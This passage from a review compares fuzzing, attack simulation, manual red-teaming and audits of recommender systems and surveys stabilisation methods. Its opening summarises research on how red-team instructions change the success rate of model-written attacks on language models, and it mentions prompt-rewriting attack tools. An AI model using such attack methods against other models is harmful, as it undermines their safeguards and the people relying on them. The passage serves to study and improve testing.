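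To measure the effect of such differences, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. A language model followed each version to write 100 attacks. The researchers tried each attack on five models, which could include the one that wrote it, making 22,500 attempts. Another model judged whether each attempt succeeded.

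| Property of the instructions | Success rate of the attacks |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the model under attack did. A typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between models. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a report of few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

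No people took part in these simulations, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown. The figures for examples are also less reliable than the number of attempts suggests. Judging by the success rates, only two of the five original texts contained examples, so the comparison is between two texts and three others that differ in many other ways, a problem the researchers acknowledge. The results for the kind of harm and the level of detail are more reliable because the researchers varied these deliberately.

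A fuzzer automates testing, but people still choose what it looks for through its heuristics, just as they do through a red team's instructions. The portfolio, for example, missed Item-Item's weaknesses because it only added ratings.

#### Combining people and programs

Majumdar and colleagues recommend pairing red-teaming with systematic testing, and Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest combining manual and automated methods in *Reality Check* (2025). Manual work is expensive and reflects the testers' biases, while automated methods scale well but may miss nuances that human testers would notice. Schwartz and colleagues also propose field tests, in which ordinary people use the system over several sessions, to check whether a weakness provoked by a red team occurs in normal use. Weaknesses found by fuzzing need to be checked in the same way.

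Ren and colleagues asked 15 red-teamers about automated red-teaming tools. Eleven had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Newer tools try to keep people involved. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) lets a tester invent a character, and a program then rewrites prompts from that character's point of view. Its attacks succeeded more often than those of the methods it was compared with, and they remained varied. All these tools work on prompts, so they would need substantial changes to test a recommender trained on ratings.

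### Audits of recommenders in use

The nearest thing to manual red-teaming for recommenders is the outside audit. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, explains that auditors start with a question and then design user profiles and sequences of actions to answer it. Volunteers or sock puppets (automated accounts that imitate users) then carry out the actions.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used sock puppets on TikTok's mobile app to test users' complaints that pressing "Not Interested" did not stop unwanted videos. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) worked with a community in Kyrgyzstan to examine whether YouTube favours colonial content there. Its automated browsers ran on machines in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language, and recorded recommendations from the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar. The researchers used each sock puppet only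 once, so that its history could not affect a later run. In an earlier audit, summarised in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 sock puppets on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Right-leaning accounts gained the most from recommendations of people the user did not follow.

A fuzzer would not have produced any of these questions, because they depend on knowing what users complain about, which languages matter in a country and when an election takes place. The faults may also be stable. If a platform favours one language over another in every version of its model, the lists hardly change after retraining and the differential oracle detects no fault.

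Auditors can't retrain the platform's model on edited data, so they can't establish whether a stranger's single rating changed somebody's list. They can run a controlled experiment on one user's input by comparing two sock puppets that differ in one respect. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that audits with real users don't allow this, because nobody can rerun a person's history with one detail altered. *The DSA's Blind Spot* adds that audits are often hard to reproduce and that their results may soon be out of date. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asks auditors to state how their limited access restricts their conclusions, which is a sensible rule for all three methods.

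### The methods side by side

| | Fuzzing | Attack simulation | Manual red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as failure | The developer, by choosing a distance and a threshold in advance | The tester, by choosing a target item and how far it has to move | The red team, within limits set by managers, clients or regulators |
| Access needed | The full training data and the means to retrain | A copy of the training data and the means to retrain | Anything from the screen alone to code and design documents |
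| Cost per test | One retraining, plus controls | One retraining, plus the work of modelling an attacker | Staff time, from half an hour to two weeks for an exercise |
| Repeatability | High, if the team keeps the modification sets and settings | High, if the team keeps the fake profiles and settings | Low, unless the team records its instructions and steps |
| Coverage | Small data changes that move many lists | The chosen items and types of attacker | Any fault that somebody thinks of and has permission to pursue |
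| Realism | Each edit is plausible, but the combination may not be | Depends on whether an attacker could add that much data unnoticed | Scenarios come from experience, but may be speculative |
| What a finding looks like | A modification set and the resulting distance | How far the target moved for a given amount of fake data | A description of a failure, often with a suggested remedy |

Which method is quickest depends on the size of the system. Fuzzing is quick on a dataset as small as MovieLens 100K. But if each retraining takes six hours, testing 100 modification sets one after another takes 25 days, while a red team can start querying the existing model immediately. A team with a very large recommender might do better to start with red-teaming and save retraining for questions it can't answer without it.

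Developers can also game a test if they know in advance how it defines failure. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a platform that replaces harmful items with variants that do just as much harm but score better in an audit. The demonstration uses synthetic data and does not show that any real platform does this, but fuzzing has the same weakness. A developer judged on TopOut could keep it at 0 by reserving tenth place on every new list for the user's former first film. A red team would probably notice that the last film on everyone's list seemed out of place. Human judgement is harder to game than a formula, though managers can pressure the people who exercise it.

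### One drug recommender, three tests

Shriver and colleagues describe how their method would apply to a system that recommends drugs that are safe to take with a given prescription. Prescriptions take the place of users, drugs take the place of items, and each record shows whether a prescription included a drug. The findings below are invented and concern a hospital system that holds 10,000 prescriptions and lists ten drugs for each.

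**Fuzzing.** Prescriptions have no star ratings to change, so the tester can only add or remove drugs in past prescriptions. This rules out AMR, which depends on differences in average ratings. The other kinds of influence still apply, with drug classes taking the place of film genres. Suppose removing ten records pushes the first suggestion off the list for 600 prescriptions, compared with 20 when the hospital retrains on unchanged data. The developers receive the ten records and may discover that the system relies on very few examples of some rare drug. They don't learn whether the old suggestions were safer than the new ones.

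In an **attack simulation**, the tester asks whether a manufacturer could get its product suggested more often, and adds invented prescriptions to a copy of the data. Suppose adding 1% more prescriptions puts the product on 300 more lists. The risk depends on who can add data. Outsiders can't normally write to a hospital's records, so the risk is small unless the hospital imports prescriptions from elsewhere. If it does, the natural response is to check those sources, whereas developers would respond to the fuzzing result by examining the algorithm.

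**Manual red-teaming.** The team includes a pharmacist, a nurse and a developer. The pharmacist suspects that the system has learned which drugs doctors prescribe together, not which are safe together. She enters a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, and the system ranks ibuprofen third, although taking the two together increases the risk of serious bleeding. The nurse asks whether a busy doctor would read the list as drugs that are safe to add or as advice to add them.

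Fuzzing would probably miss the problem with ibuprofen. If hundreds of past prescriptions contain both drugs, removing ten records hardly affects the ranking, so fuzzing would classify the dangerous suggestion as stable. The attack simulation would miss it too, because it measures only whether the manufacturer's product moves in the ranking. But no pharmacist could guess which ten records would change the first suggestion for 600 prescriptions.

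The hospital can use the pharmacist's finding to add a rule to the automated test that no list may include a drug known to interact dangerously with the prescription. A program can check every list against a table of interactions. If the fuzzer tries 100 modification sets, there are a million lists to check, but this takes very little time compared with the retraining. The program could then find a dangerous drug that appears on only one list after a single modification. The pharmacist would have missed it because she looked only at the original lists, and the automated test without the rule would have missed it because one changed list in 10,000 is far too few to exceed the threshold.

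## When is instability a defect, and what reduces it?

Whether a reliable change in many lists is a defect depends on whose data changed, what people use the lists for, and whether the new lists are worse.

### Trust, new information and equally good lists

Adomavicius and Zhang's main argument for stability is that it helps users trust a recommender. They cite consumer research in which people found online advisers less informative if the advisers' past opinions had fluctuated, and found inconsistent advice less helpful. Users who see a recommender contradict itself may likewise doubt its competence. This is plausible, but Adomavicius and Zhang left the study of how people react to unstable recommendations to future work.

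The argument is stronger in healthcare, housing and finance, which Oh names as areas where instability could do harm. A film viewer can ignore a bad list, but a patient may start the treatment a system recommends. If that recommendation changes because the hospital deleted an unrelated patient's record, nothing about this patient's condition justifies the change.

But some lists should change. Oh gives the example of a new user with very few interactions. That user's list should change when one interaction does, because each one is a large part of what the system knows about them. A change in other people's records can also be a good reason for a list to change. For example, the first report of a bad reaction to two drugs taken together should affect the advice given to everyone who takes either one.

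Some changes also barely affect quality, because several lists may be equally good. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models are almost equally accurate but make conflicting predictions. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) measures this for rankings by the share of top-ranked cases that at least one nearly equally good model would leave out. If three of the ten films on a list would each be left out by at least one such model, the share is 0.3. The amount of multiplicity varies. In *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty*, Schmidt and Hahn (2020) compared variants of a recommender and found that most made very similar sets of items available to users, with significant differences only in some cases.

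If a retrained model replaces a film with an equally good one, the harm is at most some loss of trust. But an arbitrary choice between two equally good medical treatments is itself concerning, and it would be better to show the doctor both.

### Stability and plasticity

In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026) describe a tension between retaining old patterns (stability) and learning new ones (plasticity). They suggest that news and social media may need more plasticity, while music and books may benefit from more stability.

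1. Split the data by date into an older and a newer part, and hold back some interactions from each for testing.
2. Give a random half of the items in the newer part new ID numbers, so that the algorithm treats them as items it has never seen.
3. Train an old model on the older part and a new model on both parts.
4. Measure the accuracy of both models on both test sets.

The two scores are

stability = 1 − (old model's accuracy on old test − new model's accuracy on old test),

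plasticity = new model's accuracy on new test − old model's accuracy on new test.

Stability here concerns accuracy on old data, which differs from the meaning used so far. A new model could replace most of the books on everyone's list and still score 1.

Lavoura and colleagues tried the test on five-star book reviews from Goodreads, with 2013 as the older part and 2014 as the newer. They measured accuracy as the share of 1,488 users whose held-back book appeared in their top 20.

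| Algorithm | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| UKNN (user-based neighbours) | 1.038 | 0.180 |
| BPRMF (matrix factorisation) | 0.989 | 0.283 |
| NeuMF (matrix factorisation with a neural network) | 1.008 | 0.276 |

A score above 1 means that the newer data improved accuracy on the old test. The neighbour-based method retained the most and adapted the least, which Lavoura and colleagues read as a possible trade-off. But the differences in stability are small. Each user has one book in each test set, so BPRMF had a net loss of about 16 correct recommendations and NeuMF a net gain of about 12. Such differences are hard to tell from chance without repeated training runs.

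The gap in plasticity is larger, at about 268 users for UKNN and over 400 for each of the others. But plasticity can't exceed the new model's accuracy on the new test, so a less accurate algorithm will also tend to look less adaptable.

The results also depend on how stability is defined. User-based neighbours were the most stable method in this test but the least stable in Adomavicius and Zhang's experiments, where the system receives ratings that match its own predictions. In those experiments, user-based predictions on MovieLens 100K shifted by 0.40 stars (RMSS), compared with 0.09 for matrix factorisation. A team therefore can't choose a stable algorithm by its type alone.

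### Iterative smoothing

Adomavicius and Zhang's remedy makes a system's predictions more consistent with each other by repeatedly training it on them:

1. Train the algorithm on the known ratings and predict all the missing ones.
2. Fill the empty cells with these predictions and train the algorithm again on the full table.
3. Replace the predictions with the new model's, keep the real ratings as they are, and repeat for a set number of rounds or until the predictions stop changing.

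In the original version, a separate model revises each prediction, leaving out the cell's own previous value. On MovieLens 100K this would take about 1.5 million models per round, so the experiments used a single model for all cells in each round. The table shows the results on this dataset. RMSE is the typical size of the error in predicted ratings, and lower values are better in every column.

| Algorithm | RMSS before | RMSS after | RMSE before | RMSE after |
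|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| Item-based | 0.323 | 0.135 | 0.956 | 0.932 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.087 | 0.078 | 0.944 | 0.938 |

Across three datasets, smoothing reduced RMSS by an average of 55% for the two neighbour-based methods, and accuracy improved slightly. The effect is probably large because these methods compare people by the films both have rated, which in this study could be as few as three. In a full table, every comparison uses all 1,682 films, so one more rating hardly affects it.

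The improvement in RMSS is to be expected, because the measure adds the system's own predictions to the data and smoothing has already trained the system on them. It doesn't show that the lists would withstand ten ratings chosen by a fuzzer. Predictions also outnumber real ratings by about 15 to 1 in the full table, which could make the system slower to respond to new information. Adomavicius and Zhang tested neither possibility. The method also doesn't suit very large systems. The full Netflix dataset, with 480,189 customers and 17,770 films, would have 8.5 billion cells to fill.

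### FINEST

Oh's method, FINEST, further trains (fine-tunes) an already trained sequential recommender to keep its rankings close to reference lists. An existing model produces these lists by ranking the items for every training example. In each pass through the data, FINEST picks 1% of the interactions at random and deletes each one, replaces its item with the least popular item in the catalogue, or inserts that item before it. The model trains on the altered data, with a penalty if its rankings depart from the reference lists.

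Let s(k) be the model's current score for the item in kth place on the reference list. To protect the top K items, the penalty for one training example is

Σ max(s(k+1) − s(k) + 0.1, 0), for k = 1 to K − 1,

plus

Σ max(s(k+K) − s(k) + 0.1, 0), for k = 1 to K.

The upper sum keeps the top K items in order, and the lower one keeps the next K items below them. The margin of 0.1 means that an item must lead by at least that much to avoid a penalty. The total loss is

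loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty is summed over all examples left unaltered in that pass. Oh set λ to 1. Without the prediction loss, the model could sacrifice accuracy to preserve the old order.

Suppose K is 2 and the reference order is Alien, Brazil, Casablanca, Dune. If their new scores are 3.0, 3.05, 2.5 and 1.0, Brazil has overtaken Alien and the penalty is 3.05 − 3.0 + 0.1 = 0.15. If the scores are instead 3.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 1.0, Casablanca has replaced Brazil in the top two, but the penalty is 0 because the formula never directly compares the items in places K and K + 1. This matters little in the experiments, which protected the top 100 items and measured Jaccard similarity over only the top ten.

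The next table shows how similar the top-ten lists remained after the deletion of 0.1% of the training interactions, chosen by CASPER, the graph-based search described earlier. The last column converts the similarities into the approximate number of shared items.

| Data | Model | Jaccard without FINEST | Jaccard with FINEST | Shared items, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | TiSASRec | 0.200 | 0.519 | 3.3 → 6.8 |
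| | BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.476 | 4.8 → 6.4 |
| | LSTM | 0.172 | 0.335 | 2.9 → 5.0 |
| Foursquare | TiSASRec | 0.284 | 0.650 | 4.4 → 7.9 |
| | BERT4Rec | 0.357 | 0.506 | 5.3 → 6.7 |
| | LSTM | 0.114 | 0.217 | 2.0 → 3.6 |

Accuracy improved on unmodified LastFM data, where the share of cases in which the right song made the top ten rose from 27.7% to 29.9% for TiSASRec, from 31.8% to 34.3% for BERT4Rec and from 23.5% to 25.2% for LSTM. Oh attributes the gains to the altered examples, which give the model more varied training data.

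Most of the gain in stability comes from the penalty. For BERT4Rec on LastFM, fine-tuning with the penalty but no simulated modifications raised the similarity from 0.316 to 0.435, about three quarters of the full improvement. Fine-tuning with the modifications but no penalty raised it to only 0.366.

This suggests that FINEST works mainly by making models reproduce the same old lists. Two separately retrained models can become more similar only if they share a reference, because a model trained to reproduce its own lists would preserve the differences retraining had caused. A team using FINEST should therefore keep one approved model's lists as the reference and decide when to replace them, since a system whose reference is never replaced will keep reproducing outdated preferences.

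FINEST may also be reducing retraining noise more than the effects of particular records. BERT4Rec's lists on LastFM changed as much after random deletions as after CASPER's deletions, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.316 in both cases.

Fine-tuning took 6.6 hours on a version of MovieLens with ten million interactions. Oh warns that altering a much larger share of the data, or setting λ high, can reduce accuracy. The method also stabilises every list, including new users' lists that should change, and Oh leaves the question of which lists to exempt to later work.

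### What a stability guarantee covers

FINEST does not guarantee that a particular change to the data will leave a list unchanged. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves a stability guarantee that holds for any dataset, by not requiring a top-ten list to have exactly ten items.

A developer can stabilise scoring and selection separately. For scoring, one option is bagging, which trains a model on each of many random samples of the data and averages the results. Each record appears in only some of the samples, which limits its effect on the average. If an algorithm's scores are bounded, bagging guarantees that at most a fraction δ of the records would shift the scores by ε or more if removed. In this guarantee, ε²δ is inversely proportional to the number of records, so halving ε at the same δ takes four times as much data.

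A tiny change in scores can still swap two items in the sorted list, so Liang and colleagues replace the usual cutoff with an inflated top-k, which returns extra items when there is a near-tie for the last place. If only two items are candidates for that place, it returns both when their scores differ by less than ε/√2. In the earlier example, the tenth and eleventh films have predicted ratings of 4.31 and 4.30. An ε of 0.02 gives a limit of about 0.014, so the user gets all eleven films. The user still gets the same eleven if a data change reverses the two ratings.

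The inflated top-k guarantees that, for at least a share 1 − δ of the records, removing that record alone produces a list with at least k items in common with the original. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the data and does not weaken as the catalogue grows. The inflated top-k also returns exactly k items as often as any comparable rule with the same guarantee.

Liang and colleagues tested the selection rule on Netflix ratings. They drew 1,000 users at random, ranked the films by a slightly adjusted average rating, removed each user in turn and compared the top 20. They repeated this 100 times.

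| Rule | Removals that left fewer than 20 films in common, average | Worst sample | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top 20 | 12.05% | 85.3% | 20 |
| Inflated top 20 | 0.94% | 3.8% | 21.22 |

Failures became about 13 times rarer when the list grew by little more than one film. Part of the improvement comes from the failure criterion, since a list of 21 films can lose one and still share 20 with the previous list. The average Jaccard similarity was already 0.988 with the ordinary rule and rose only to 0.991.

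The guarantee also allows failure for a share δ of the records, which a fuzzer's guided search may find. It doesn't cover ten changes made together, and it applies to one ranking, whereas a personalised system has one for each user. If δ were 1% for each of the 943 MovieLens users, removing a record could disrupt an average of nine people's lists. Finally, the interface has to show the extra items. If the page has room for only ten films, the program must drop one of the eleven, so it again has to choose between near-tied films.

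### Anchoring the scores

Another way to prevent swaps is to make the scores themselves less responsive. Urmian, Liu and Khalil (2026), in *Decoupled Learning and Selection in Slate Recommendation for Privacy and Stability*, study slates, their term for the lists that users see. They blend the score from a frequently updated model with an anchor, a score that stays fixed:

blended score = w × anchor + (1 − w) × updated score.

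With w = 0.75, only a quarter of any error in the updated score reaches the blended one.

Let γ be the gap in anchor score between the last item on the list and the best item left out. If the updated scores equal the anchor plus independent random errors of size σ, the probability that the blended top K contains different items is at most

K × (C − K) × exp(−γ² / (4(1 − w)²σ²)),

where C is the number of candidates. An item can only join the list by overtaking one already on it. There are K × (C − K) such pairs, and the exponential term limits the probability for each. The formula bounds the chance of any change in the set, not the number of items that change.

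A list of ten from 100 candidates gives 900 pairs. If γ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, the bound without an anchor is 189, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. With an anchor and w = 0.75, the bound is about one in 80 million. The anchor has such a large effect because 1 − w is squared inside the exponential.

To check the formula, Urmian and colleagues built artificial candidate pools with known gaps, added random errors to the scores, and ran 32,000 trials for each setting. They divided the observed rate of change by the number of pairs and plotted its logarithm against γ²/((1 − w)²σ²). The formula has a slope of −0.25, and the measured slope was −0.220 (95% confidence interval −0.231 to −0.210). The rate therefore fell almost exponentially, but slightly more slowly than in the formula. This doesn't contradict the formula, which is only an upper bound. The fit used eight settings,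 which the researchers selected by a rule they had not preregistered.

With real anchors, the lists were less stable than in the example. On MovieLens data, raising w from 0 to 0.75 reduced the share of trials with a changed top-K set from 41% to 11% at the lowest noise level and from 88% to 41% at the highest. Many real candidates have nearly equal scores, and the bound gives little protection when γ is close to 0.

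Urmian and colleagues also give a way to check whether small data changes could alter an individual list, including one that balances relevance with variety. The program builds the list one item at a time and records the smallest gap between a chosen item's value and that of the next-best candidate. If every candidate's value changes by less than half that gap, the list and its order must stay the same. A list that fails this check may still be unchanged. On data from Open University students, the median smallest gap was 0.0007, so the check can guarantee that a typical list is stable only when the changes in value are very small.

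These experiments added noise directly to the scores instead of modifying the training data and retraining. In a fuzzing test, the protection would depend on keeping the anchor fixed, because an anchor retrained on the modified data could move too. Anchoring also shrinks score changes that reflect real information as much as those caused by noise. If new data should raise a film's score by 0.4, w = 0.75 allows a rise of only 0.1. At w = 1, the lists are stable because the system does not use the updated model.

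### From a failed test to a fix

Shriver and colleagues measured how well fuzzing finds unstable rankings, but not how well developers can repair them. As an example of how a team might attempt a repair, suppose ten added ratings remove the first film from the lists of 400 MovieLens users, and fresh training runs with an unmodified control confirm the effect.

The team should first find out which of the ten ratings matter. It can leave out one rating at a time and retrain, which takes 20 minutes at two minutes per run. If no single omission makes a difference, several ratings may have the same effect, so the team should also test each one alone. The cause might be, for example, a one-star rating for a film that previously had only a single five-star rating.

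The fuzzer invented the one-star rating, so there is nothing to clean in this case. The problem is that one genuine five-star rating was enough to put the film at the top of so many lists. Lowering the scores of films with few ratings might fix this. In their Netflix test, Liang and colleagues divided the sum of a film's ratings by the number of ratings plus one. Without this adjustment, they often found ties near the top between films with only a few ratings, all of them fives.

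| Film's ratings | Plain average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| One five | 5 | 2.5 |
| One five and one one | 3 | 2 |
| 200 ratings that average 4 | 4 | 3.98 |
| The same 200 and one one | 3.99 | 3.97 |

With the adjustment, the rarely rated film no longer starts at the top, so a single bad rating can't move it down from there. In matrix factorisation, a stronger penalty on large parameter values has a similar effect. However, a good new film then needs more ratings before the system recommends it widely.

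If removing ratings caused the failure, the records are real and the team can inspect them. It should delete duplicates and ratings by automated accounts. It is usually better to give genuine ratings less weight than to delete them, because deleting them would discard someone's opinions and repeat the change that disturbed the lists. For example, the team could cap each person's total weight at 106, the average number of ratings per user, so that each rating by someone with 700 would count for about 0.15.

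The team should keep the modification set as a regression test and run it on every release to check that the old fault has not returned. It also needs to store the original dataset, because the modifications may refer to users or films that later disappear from the live data.

A repaired system can pass the old test and still be unstable if the fix fits that test too closely. If the team blocks the ten MovieLens films that have only five-star ratings, every modification set aimed at those films will pass, but a film with one five and one four may take their place and be almost as fragile. The team should therefore recompute the influence scores from the repaired system's lists and generate new modification sets. Adomavicius and Zhang took a similar precaution with iterative smoothing by using half of the empty cells to choose the number of rounds and reserving the other half to measure the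 final stability.

If the new sets reveal another failure, they become regression tests too, and the team needs another batch to judge the next fix. The team should also run a test where the lists should change, such as Lavoura and colleagues' test with renumbered items. Otherwise, a developer could pass every stability test by setting the anchor weight to 1.
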